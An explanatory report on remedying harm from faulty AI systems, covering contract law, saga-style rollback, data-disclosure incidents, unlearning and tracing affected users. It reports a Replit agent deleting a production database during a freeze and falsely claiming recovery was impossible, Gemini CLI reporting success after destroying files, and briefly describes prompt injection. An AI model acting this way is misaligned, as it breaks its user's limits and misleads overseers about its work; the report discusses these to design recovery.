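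Article 7 deals with who is responsible. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Article 8 then provides a way out. The other party may not rely on the action if, in all the circumstances, two conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action; and
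- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Air Canada could not have used this exception against Moffatt, because the second condition fails. The dealer with the one-dollar car would have a good case, though it might have more trouble with the first condition, because any business that uses a language model now has reason to expect some wrong answers. A court would have to decide whether the dealer should have foreseen errors in general or this particular kind of error. *Quoine* would also remain hard, because Article 8 does not specify when the other party must have known, and B2C2 knew only the next morning.

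UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional, so a state can adopt the rest of the law without it. The parties can also agree on a different rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms that businesses could use, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. An operator can easily protect itself against liability like Quoine's by putting a clear clause on cancelling erroneous transactions in the agreement itself, not in a separate notice. The clause would not help customers who had already acted on the deal.

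### Knight Capital's failed rollback

An operator that cannot cancel a mistaken transaction can only offset it with another. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, did this in August 2012, after an attempted rollback had made its losses worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' large orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July it installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag now started the new function on the seven updated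 servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once they had filled the large one. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count to another place in the program without retesting Power Peg. As a result, when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders without limit. The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes.

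While this was going on, Knight's engineers understandably tried to undo the latest change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and the old Power Peg function was still on those servers. Without the new code, the flag started Power Peg there too, as it had on the eighth server.

The engineers had restored the old code but not the conditions in which it used to run. The operator of an AI system takes the same risk if it puts back last month's model but keeps this month's tools and system prompt. The operator needs a way to stop the system completely while it works out what is wrong. Stopping SMARS would have cost Knight far less than repairing it while it was trading.

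By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion. It could close these positions only by trading in the opposite direction, at whatever prices others offered. Popper (2012) reported in The New York Times that this cost Knight $440 million, and the SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million.

The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. Even in those six, it cancelled only trades beyond a set price. For the stock KWK, for example, it cancelled trades at $5.91 or above, according to Mondo Visione.

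The limits came from rules that followed the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, a report on remarks by then SEC chair Mary Schapiro, an exchange could cancel a trade in a stock priced at $25 or less only if it was at least 10% away from the price that had triggered an automatic trading halt. The limit was 5% for stocks priced above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for those above $50. Most of Knight's trades were unwanted but not at extreme prices. Schapiro refused to go beyond the rules, saying there was no good reason to spread the losses from Knight's technology mistakes across the market.

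This policy protected people who had traded with Knight in good faith and may already have resold the shares, but it did not help everyone harmed by Knight's orders. Those orders moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and the SEC noted that some other traders got worse prices as a result, while others got better ones. The traders who got worse prices are harmed persons as this report uses the term, although many had probably never dealt with Knight. Finding them would require the exchanges' records as well as Knight's own.

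### How to undo a series of actions

When Knight sold the unwanted shares, it took a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Database engineers have a systematic way to organise such actions. This method suits AI agents because they often carry out a task as a series of steps in different companies' systems.

Within a single database, a program can group several changes into a transaction. Either all of them take effect or none do, and other users don't see the half-finished state. This is impractical if a task takes hours or involves several organisations, because a hotel will not freeze its bookings while an airline makes up its mind. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long tasks. The programmer divides the task into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect at once, and stores an offsetting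 step *C* for each. If every step succeeds, the saga is complete. If step *j* + 1 fails, the system runs the offsetting steps for everything done so far, starting with the latest:

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

Suppose an AI agent is arranging a trip. It books a hotel, charges the customer's card, emails the person she is visiting and then tries to buy a train ticket, but the train is full.

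| Step | Action | Stored offsetting step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a hotel room for Friday | Cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |
| 2 | Charge the card £300 | Refund £300 | A few days without the money |
| 3 | Email the host that she arrives on Friday | Email a correction | Anything the host has done in the meantime |
| 4 | Buy a train ticket | None, because this step failed | Nothing |

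The system now sends the correction, refunds the card and cancels the hotel, in that order. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a refund may need the booking number, which could be harder to use after the booking is cancelled.

The first two offsetting steps nearly restore the starting position, but the third, the correction sent to the host, does not, because the host has already read the original email. The host may have taken Friday off work or cancelled other plans, and the correction can only prevent further changes like these. The best remedy is for the agent to buy the train ticket before it emails anyone. More generally, an agent should leave actions it can't undo until everything that might fail has succeeded.

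A saga also runs its offsetting steps only when the system detects a failure. A faulty AI version usually completes every step without an error message, and the operator finds out days later that it booked the wrong Friday. The stored offsetting steps still give the operator a list of what to undo for each customer. But by then the hotel's free cancellation deadline may have passed, and some customers will have adapted to the mistake and want to keep the booking. Reversing everything automatically could harm them a second time and, as Quoine found, may also break a contract. The operator should ask first wherever the customer has a real choice.

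Tasks with more steps are harder to undo completely. If each offsetting step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task will be fully undone only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, this rises to about 90%. The offsetting steps therefore need testing. They should also be safe to repeat, so that if the system retries a refund after losing its connection, the customer is not paid twice.

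### Why an agent should not be in charge of its own undo

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes two incidents that show how badly an agent can misjudge what it has done. In one, from 2025, Jason Lemkin, a user of the coding service Replit, told its AI agent to touch nothing during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The agent deleted his live production database, then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

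In the second case, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that types commands on the user's computer, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a folder that didn't exist, which destroyed them. On some systems, such a command renames the file instead, so each new file overwrites the last. The agent found the old folder empty and reported success. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it searched for the files in a place that had never existed.

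Lemkin's agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible, and Gemini's agent tried to recover files it had already destroyed. Vanlightly calls the underlying problem drift, meaning that the agent's picture of the system no longer matches the system itself. An agent that has drifted will plan its repairs from the same false picture and could do further damage.

The means of recovery should therefore be set up outside the agent before it starts work. Vanlightly borrows several methods from databases and file systems. A journal records each operation before the system carries it out, so people can reconstruct what happened even if the agent's own account is wrong. Versioned storage keeps the old copy of a file when someone saves a new one. Read-only backups are copies the agent can't change or delete. None of these can undo an email or a payment, and even a restored database lacks whatever customers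 entered after the last backup. Someone has to find the missing entries by comparing the restored data with other records, such as payment receipts.

### Faulty outputs in records, code and training data

Systems also store what a model writes and use it again. Suppose the bank's assistant adds a note to the customer's file after every conversation. The files of the 250 customers who got the wrong answer now contain the false claim that the loan has no early repayment fee. The restored version reads the file before it answers, and repeats the error. Staff who read the file may repeat it too. The marketing department might use the notes to choose whom to invite to repay early, which would spread the mistake to people who never asked. Similarly, a faulty heart-risk calculator in England left wrong scores in patients' records.

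Errors in an assistant's memory of its user are harder to notice, since few people read it. A flattering model might have written that a user's family is holding her back. Resetting the memory removes that entry along with everything useful the assistant had learned. Deleting only the entries from the exposure window is better, if the system recorded when it made each one.

Code written by a model can keep producing errors after the model is rolled back. If a coding assistant writes a function that rounds interest the wrong way, the function will keep doing so every night, and developers may copy it into other programs. Version-control systems, which record every change to a body of code, help developers find the faulty function, and some coding tools also sign the changes they make. But if a developer pastes an answer from a chat window, the record shows only the developer's name.

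The slowest route is through training data, since companies train later models on conversations and users' ratings of them. People often like flattery, so answers from a flattering version could look like good examples. An operator can easily leave conversations from the exposure window out of the next training set. If it has already trained a model on them, deleting them will not change that model, and the operator may have to retrain from an earlier point.

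Searching for the wrong statement is an unreliable way to find these copies. A search of the bank's files for "no early repayment fee" would turn up customers whose loans really have none, and miss notes that word it differently. A provenance record solves this by storing with each item which version produced it, when, and from what other items. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such records, in 2013. PROV can record that a model run generated a note and that a mailing list derives from the note.

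With these links, the bank can trace forwards from everything the faulty version produced. It would find the 250 notes, then the mailing list built from them, then the customers on that list. Each linked item needs checking but may not be an error, because a customer may be on a list for several reasons. The bank cannot use the links to trace text beyond the point where someone retyped or copied it without its label.

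When the bank corrects a note, it should keep the old text, mark it as wrong so that neither staff nor the assistant uses it again, and add the correction. Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot of what the chatbot had said, but most of the bank's customers will not have taken one, so the faulty note may be their only evidence.

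## Data already disclosed

An operator can correct a false claim its chatbot made to a customer, but data that a system discloses to the wrong person is usually true, so there is nothing to correct. The recipient can also copy the data and pass it on, and nothing the operator does later will make anyone forget it. No compensating action can make a disclosed diagnosis secret again, whereas a refund can offset a mistaken charge.

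Wrong advice normally harms the person who receives it, but a disclosure harms someone else, who may not have used the system that day. The operator therefore needs one list of the people whose data got out, so it can warn them, and another of the people who received the data, so it can ask them to delete it.

### One user's data on another user's screen

An early case was the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, which was in the software around the model. OpenAI explained that its servers kept user information in a cache and fetched it over a shared pool of connections. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for responses. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the connection, and the next, unrelated request could receive it. This usually produced an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, the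 user saw another person's information as if it were their own.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of another user's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The fault may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

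Another subscriber could see these details only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or a particular account page during those hours, so OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else. It took ChatGPT offline, patched the bug, combined several data sources to identify the affected subscribers and told them that their payment information might have been exposed. The notice it described did not cover chat titles, although a title that names an illness may reveal more than four digits of a card number. OpenAI was also confident that there was "no ongoing risk to users' data", which it could know about the bug but not about every email that had gone to the wrong person.

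### Restricted files and misdirected messages

Workplace assistants search a company's files and emails to answer questions. If their access is too broad, an employee who asks about pay might get a summary of a salary file that was meant for managers.

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 was milder. Willing (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that the assistant summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite labels and rules meant to keep it out. Microsoft told The Stack that this gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, Microsoft's worldwide configuration update fixed most of the problem, because the summaries had reached only people who were allowed to see the information. But a user could have pasted a summary into a document that lacked the original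 label.

A tool that sends messages can also disclose data. In April 2026 an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singaporean company that sells barbecued meat, used a generative AI tool to write a program for marketing emails. The employee did not tell the tool to keep recipients from seeing one another's addresses. The program emailed customers in batches of about 1,000, and everyone in a batch could see the other addresses, according to AsiaOne's *Nearly 100,000 affected* (2026). About 999 other people could see each of the nearly 100,000 customers' addresses, for a total of almost 100 million separate disclosures. When testing the program, the employee had checked only its activity logs, not an actual email. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission attributed the incident to human error, not to a malfunction of the AI tool, and saw no evidence of misuse.

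### Shared chats in search results and archives

Most chatbots have a share button that puts a copy of a conversation at its own web address. In 2025 ChatGPT also let users make these copies discoverable by search engines. Fast Company reported on 30 July that thousands of chats were appearing in Google. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* later described a dataset of about 100,000, and OpenAI did not dispute the figure. OpenAI removed the option, as Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. It also tagged the pages to keep search engines from listing them and asked Google to drop them. Tens of thousands of links disappeared from the results, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

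Other copies survived in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations there. In one, a user in an Arabic-speaking country had asked for a story mocking the president, and the context could have identified the user. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said that OpenAI had not asked for the chats to be excluded and that the archive would probably agree if it did. Asking would have taken OpenAI almost no effort. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes a wider collection in the Wayback Machine, from several companies' chatbots. Meta's AI app exposed chats more directly. Its share feature posted them to a public feed, often without users realising, as Fortune (2025) reported.

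The problem returned in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude in Google results. TechSpot put the number of conversations at 200 or more. Some contained names, addresses and the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (Schneier, 2026) also mentions a therapy app and a dashboard that seemed to analyse medical bills, both of which users had built with Claude.

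Anthropic replied that users control what they share. It told Axios that search engines could find a chat only after someone had posted its link somewhere they could see, such as a forum. But the person who posted a link may not have been the person who wrote the chat. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, critics also objected that the label "Anyone with a link" did not make clear that a conversation could appear in search results. The chats soon disappeared from Google's results for that phrase, but Nolan found that many of the pages still opened for anyone who had the link.

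### Stopping the disclosure and removing public copies

Closing the route through which data leaks protects every kind of data, but only if it has not yet gone out. OpenAI did this by taking ChatGPT offline, and Bee Cheng Hiang did it by halting its mailing. For shared chats, it means ending public access to the pages themselves. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* points out that Google can hide a page from its own results but cannot take it off the web, and that other search engines may still list it.

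As with chat histories, the operator should save a protected record before deleting anything. The record should show what data was visible and for how long. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) puts verifying the exposure and preserving evidence before containment.

Once the pages are closed, the operator can ask search engines to remove the links and any stored text, and then ask archives to remove their copies. If a page is still open, a search engine may find it again. Removal is most useful for data that stays sensitive for years, such as a medical history, and that few people have found yet. It doesn't affect copies people have already saved. Removal is too slow to rely on for a leaked password, so changing the password works better.

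### Asking recipients to delete what they received

If the operator knows who received the data, it can ask them to delete it and confirm the deletion in writing. An Ontario hospital tried this after Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, recorded a September 2024 meeting at which physicians discussed seven liver patients. A physician who had left the hospital in 2023 still had the meeting in his personal calendar, and Otter.ai, which he had recently installed on his own device, used the link there to join. It then emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript. The material included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

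According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), the hospital told everyone on the 65-person recipient list to delete the email. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete its own copy, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital itself write to Otter.ai and that it delete the email from the other 12 recipients' hospital accounts, which it could do without their help.

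Conditions were favourable because the list was short and many recipients had attended the meeting anyway. Even so, with 65 people, complete deletion is far from certain. If each person has a 99% chance of deleting every copy, independently of the others, the chance that no copy remains is 0.99⁶⁵, or about 52%. The requests are still worth making because each deletion leaves one fewer copy that could leak again.

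Written confirmation of deletion is most useful when a few cooperative people hold permanent data, such as a diagnosis. For Bee Cheng Hiang, asking 100,000 customers for confirmation would have been out of proportion to the harm from a visible email address. Asking is also pointless when the data was stolen. In an attack called prompt injection, for example, attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent that reads it sends them its user's files. The operator then has to assume that the attackers will keep the data.

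Email programs also offer a recall function, meant to retrieve a sent message, but it often fails. PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd* describes a Singaporean property manager's failed attempt to recall a misdirected email.

### Replacing data and watching for misuse

Some data is valuable only because it opens something. The owner can then make it worthless by changing the lock, however many copies exist.

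| Disclosed data | Can the owner replace it? | What a recipient can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, within minutes | Try it on other accounts where the owner used it |
| Private key to a cryptocurrency wallet | No, but the owner can move the money to a new wallet | Nothing much, if the owner moves the money first |
| Payment card number | Yes, the bank issues a new card | Use the accompanying name and address in a scam |
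| Home address | Only by moving house | Turn up at the door |
| Diagnosis | No | Tell an employer, an insurer or the family |

People should deal with exposed passwords and keys before sending any request to a search engine. Anyone who found a cryptocurrency wallet key in a shared Claude chat could empty the wallet at once, and no bank could reverse the transfer.

Watching for misuse helps when a criminal can only use the data in places that keep records. Server logs show attempts to use a cancelled key. Credit monitoring alerts people when someone applies for a loan in their name, so it helps when identity numbers or dates of birth have been disclosed, though it does not prevent the application. It does not help with a disclosed diagnosis, because an employer who rejects a candidate over an illness leaves no trace in a credit file.

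### Whether people take protective steps

Many people don't change their passwords after a breach. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?*, studied password data recorded on the computers of 249 volunteers. Of the 63 who had accounts on breached sites, 33% changed their password there, and only 13% did so within three months of the announcement. They rarely changed the same or similar passwords on other sites. The sample is small, and some of the 63 may never have heard about the breach.

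Surveys suggest higher uptake of credit monitoring than enrolment records do. In *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016), by Ablon and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 62% of American respondents who had been offered free monitoring said they had accepted it. But after hackers stole the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, only about 3 million had enrolled in the free services by September 2018, according to *Data Breaches* (2019) by the US Government Accountability Office. People who remember a breach notice are probably more likely to have acted on it, so the enrolment figure is the safer basis for planning.

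Many people will ignore a notification letter, so an operator should do as much as it can without waiting for users to act. It can cancel passwords for its own service and make everyone choose new ones. If a user pasted another company's access key into a chat, the operator can report the key to that company, which may be able to cancel it. The letter is then needed only for steps the operator can't take, such as changing a password that a user reused elsewhere.

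### Why unlearning does not recall an answer

A model can also disclose data that it memorised in training. Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on particular data. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation by dividing the data among several models and combining their answers. To remove one record, they had to retrain only the model that had used it, starting from a version saved before that model was trained on the record.

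Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights to make the unwanted text less likely, but they may only hide the text. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the models retained 83%.

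Like a rollback, even perfect unlearning affects only future answers. Suppose a model reveals a patient's diagnosis to three users before its developer makes it unlearn the diagnosis. Those users still know the diagnosis, and their chat histories still contain it, even though the model will no longer reveal it to anyone else.

Unlearning would not have helped in the incidents above, because the data did not come from a model's weights. The data exposed in March 2023 came from a temporary store, the shared chats were web pages, and the hospital's transcript was a recording of a meeting. Unlearning could become relevant if another company trains a model on the archived chats, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not remove them from that company's model.

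## Tracing which users a faulty version affected

An operator can't send corrections, refunds or warnings without knowing which users a fault affected. Often it knows only that its system was faulty between two dates. Identifying the affected users takes six steps, illustrated here with the bank whose assistant wrongly told customers that they could repay a loan early for free.

1. Describe the fault precisely. The bank writes: "The assistant told a customer whose loan has an early repayment fee that there was none." Two reviewers who read the same conversation should reach the same verdict, which they might not if the description were "poor answers about loans".
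2. Fix the exposure window. The bank finds the first and last moments at which any server ran the faulty version. They are three days apart.
3. Join the request logs to version identifiers. For every request in those three days, the bank looks up which version answered it. This gives the 10,000 exposed users.
4. Test which outputs were faulty. Of the 400 customers who asked about early repayment, 250 got the wrong answer.
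5. Rank the cases by likely severity. Customers who asked how to repay this week come before those who were only comparing options.
6. Link accounts to people the bank can contact. It looks up addresses and adds any co-borrowers from the loan files.

The bank can act before finishing every step. If the assistant had given dangerous medical advice, its operator should warn all exposed users after step 3 and work out later which of them got the bad answer.

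### What each log entry must contain

A log is a record to which a system adds an entry for every request. Operators mostly design logs to keep a service running, so an entry may not identify the customer or include the system's response. To trace affected users, each entry needs the following.

| Field | What the operator uses it for |
|---|---|
| Time of the request and the response | Placing the request inside or outside the exposure window |
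| Version identifier | Telling which configuration produced the answer |
| Server and route | Finding faults that occurred on only some machines |
| Account, conversation and session identifiers | Grouping requests by person and putting them in order |
| Full input, including earlier messages, stored memory and retrieved documents | Rerunning the request |
| Output as the user received it | Judging what the system told this person |
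| Tool calls and their results, with matching identifiers | Finding out what an agent did |
| Request identifier shared with the deployer | Letting the deployer find its own customer |

The faulty ChatGPT update and the versions before and after it were all called GPT-4o, so a model's name is not enough to identify a version. A safer identifier is a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the whole configuration, so that changing one word of the system prompt changes the code. The operator must also archive the configuration behind each code to be able to tell what changed.

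Without a version identifier, the operator has to infer which version handled a request from the time of the request and its records of what each server was running. This is unreliable while one version is replacing another. If OpenAI moved its traffic evenly over the 24 hours of the GPT-4o rollback, a user who sent a message six hours in still had a 75% chance of reaching the faulty version.

### How a small fault reached 30% of users

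In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of some answers from its Claude models. One of them sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. According to Anthropic's postmortem of 17 September, this fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also notes. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

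The share of users is so much larger than the share of requests because each user sends many requests. If each request has a probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, then a user who sends *k* requests has this chance of at least one failure:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 0.8% and a user sends 45 requests, the result is 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30%. A programmer can easily send 45 messages to a coding tool in a few days.

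The match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence, because requests to Anthropic's servers were not independent. The company described its routing as "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong kind of server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Suppose a user's 45 requests belong to nine conversations of five requests each, and each conversation stays on one kind of server. The routing then has only nine chances to go wrong, and the user's risk falls to 1 − 0.992⁹, or about 7%.

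The average number of misrouted requests per user is 0.36 in both cases. Affected users have about 1.2 misrouted requests each on average with independent routing, but about five with sticky routing. Sticky routing therefore affects fewer users but harms each of them more. The real figure of 30% probably reflects the much higher rates after 29 August, heavier use of the tool, or both.

An operator that reports only the share of bad requests can make a fault look small. The number of users who had at least one bad request is more informative, and a breakdown of how many each user had is better still, but Anthropic did not publish one. To calculate its 30% figure, the company must have linked misrouted requests to users, at least for a sample, so it could perhaps have listed the affected accounts. Its postmortem does not mention contacting the affected users.

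### Why the exposure window keeps moving

An operator's first estimate of an exposure window is often wrong. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident page, listed two resolved faults. The routing fault had run from 5 August to 4 September, and another had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second fault had also affected Claude Opus 3. A list of exposed users drawn up on 9 September would have left out everyone who used that model.

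The end of the window is also easy to misjudge. For tracing, the window closes when the last faulty server stops answering requests, which can be days after the first one gets the fix. According to the postmortem, Anthropic began installing its routing fix on 4 September but did not finish until 16 September on its own platform and Google Cloud, and 18 September on Amazon's cloud.

The period when a fault was active and the share of requests it affected can also differ by channel. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A company that used Claude only through Google could nearly rule itself out, but only if it was told those figures.

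### Three faults without a change of model

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed another run of complaints to three changes the company had made to the software around its models. The changes did not alter the weights or affect programs that called the models directly. A log that recorded only the model's name would not have shown them. The table lists each change and the log data needed to find the people exposed to it.

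| Change | Dates in 2026 | Exposed users | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, so the model reasoned less before answering | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Effort setting of each request |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of those models who resumed a session after more than an hour | Time of each message and release of Claude Code |
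| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 | System prompt of each request |

The lower effort setting and the deletion bug overlapped for twelve days, so some users had both problems at once. Because each change hit different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March and resolved the last problem on 20 April. At first it could not tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug, which took more than a week to trace.

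Tracing can sometimes identify only which users were exposed to a fault, as with the instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. An effect of that size is detectable across many answers, but nobody can tell whether the instruction caused a particular programmer's bad result.

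Anthropic published no count of affected users. On 23 April it reset the usage limits of all subscribers, which required no tracing. The reset suited one of the losses well, because the company believed the deletion bug had made some users' limits run out too fast. Subscribers unaffected by the faults also got the extra usage.

The reset did little for people with other losses. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals had warned of dangerously degraded code. Someone who cancelled in March had no usage limit to reset, and extra usage does not help a company find which of its programs contain code from the bad weeks. Giving everyone the same benefit is a reasonable way to compensate for small losses that an operator can't tell apart. For larger losses, the operator still needs to find the people affected or give them a way to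 come forward.

### Finding the faulty answers

Once an operator has a list of exposed users, it can find out which of them got faulty answers by rerunning their prompts, searching the stored answers with a classifier, or having people read a sample.

The operator can rerun stored prompts on both the faulty version and its predecessor and compare the answers. This is a good way to find which kinds of question trigger a fault. It is also the best way to assess flattery, because the operator has to judge it against the previous version's answers.

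A rerun has to include everything that was in the model's context. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examined two collections of conversations and found that about half of the elements of a user's request appeared only in earlier messages, so rerunning the last message alone would often test a different question. With an agent, the operator must also replace the real tools with simulated ones, or the rerun may resend any emails the agent sent.

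Rerunning a user's input can't establish what that user was told, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. The same input can produce a wrong answer one time and a right one the next. If a faulty version answers a question wrongly in 10% of runs, ten reruns will all come out right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 was even harder to reproduce, because it came and went depending on which operations the computer had run before and whether the engineers' debugging tools were switched on. If the operator has stored the original answer, it shows what the user was told, and reruns only help to interpret it.

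A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here faulty and not faulty. It is often another language model, which reads each conversation and compares it with the description from step 1. Some faults can be found without a language model. One of Anthropic's 2025 faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a simple text search can find most of those answers. Finding a wrong claim about a fee requires a program that can recognise the meaning, because the claim can be worded in hundreds of ways.

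Reading conversations by hand is slow, but it provides the judgments against which the other methods are checked. Before trusting a classifier, the operator should count its mistakes on conversations that people have already judged, preferably with two reviewers for each. If the fault is rare, a random sample will contain too few examples for this. At a 1% fault rate, 1,000 random conversations will include about ten faulty ones, too few to distinguish a classifier that catches 90% of them from one that catches 75%. Reviewers should read a random sample to estimate how common the fault is, then look for more examples in the conversations most likely to contain it.

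### What a classifier's mistakes mean for notification

Suppose the exposure window contains 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1% are faulty. A classifier catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not faulty | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flags, or 31%, are correct. Sound conversations outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a 2% error rate among them produces more than twice as many false alarms as correct flags. Reducing that rate to 0.2% would leave 1,980 false alarms and make 82% of the flags correct. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would find 900 more affected people but increase the share of correct flags only to about 33%.

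A more precise description of the fault often helps more than a better classifier. If the bank ran the same classifier on all 10,000 exposed customers, with one conversation each, it would get 420 flags, of which 225 would be correct. If it ran the classifier only on the 400 who had asked about early repayment, it would get 228 flags, including the same 225 correct ones. However, the topic filter could miss someone, such as a customer who asked about "clearing the balance".

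In the larger example, staff could read all 28,800 flagged conversations. At two minutes each, this would take 960 hours, or 24 people working for a week. A large company could afford that, and it would be worthwhile if a false notice could do harm. Someone who gets an unfounded warning about medical advice might stop a treatment they need.

When an error costs users money, the operator can often skip the review. Suppose all the faulty conversations concern the bank's £500 fee and, as before, 40 in every 250 people who get the wrong answer repay early. The expected loss per flag is then 0.3125 × 0.16 × £500, or £25. An email costs almost nothing, and a customer who was never misled loses only a minute reading it, so the bank should email everyone the classifier flagged, quoting the answer they received and stating the correct fee.

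The 1,000 missed conversations are harder to deal with. They make up about 0.1% of those the classifier did not flag, so if staff read 1,000 of these at random, there is a 36% chance they will find none. Even if they read 3,000 and found none, there could still be nearly 1,000 faulty ones among the 971,200. An operator therefore can't truthfully tell the public that it has contacted everyone affected. It can publish the wrong answer alongside the correct one, show both inside the product to all exposed users, and let people report cases the search missed.

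People who do come forward may have no proof that the faulty version affected them, and the operator's records may not show whether it did. The operator then has to decide how to resolve the doubt. It could adopt a beneficial assumption, which fills a gap in the records in the customer's favour.

Ranking by severity also changes whom to contact first. If a flagged answer told someone to stop taking heart medicine, that person should get a phone call the same day, even if the flag has only a 31% chance of being right. Someone who was definitely given the wrong opening time for a branch can be told later or not at all. The direction of the error also matters. After the English heart-risk calculator error, some patients might have been taking statins needlessly, and others might have been going without statins they needed.

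### When the records are missing or someone else has them

All of this depends on having the logs. An operator may have deleted them on schedule, never recorded the outputs, or promised business customers not to store their conversations. In that case, it can sometimes trace affected users through their losses instead. The bank's accounts show everyone who paid an early repayment fee. If 120 customers paid one in the month after the fault and about 80 do so in a normal month, roughly 40 of the payments may have resulted from the fault. The accounts can't show which 40, but the bank can write to all 120 customers and ask what the assistant told them. Some will still have the conversation on their phones.

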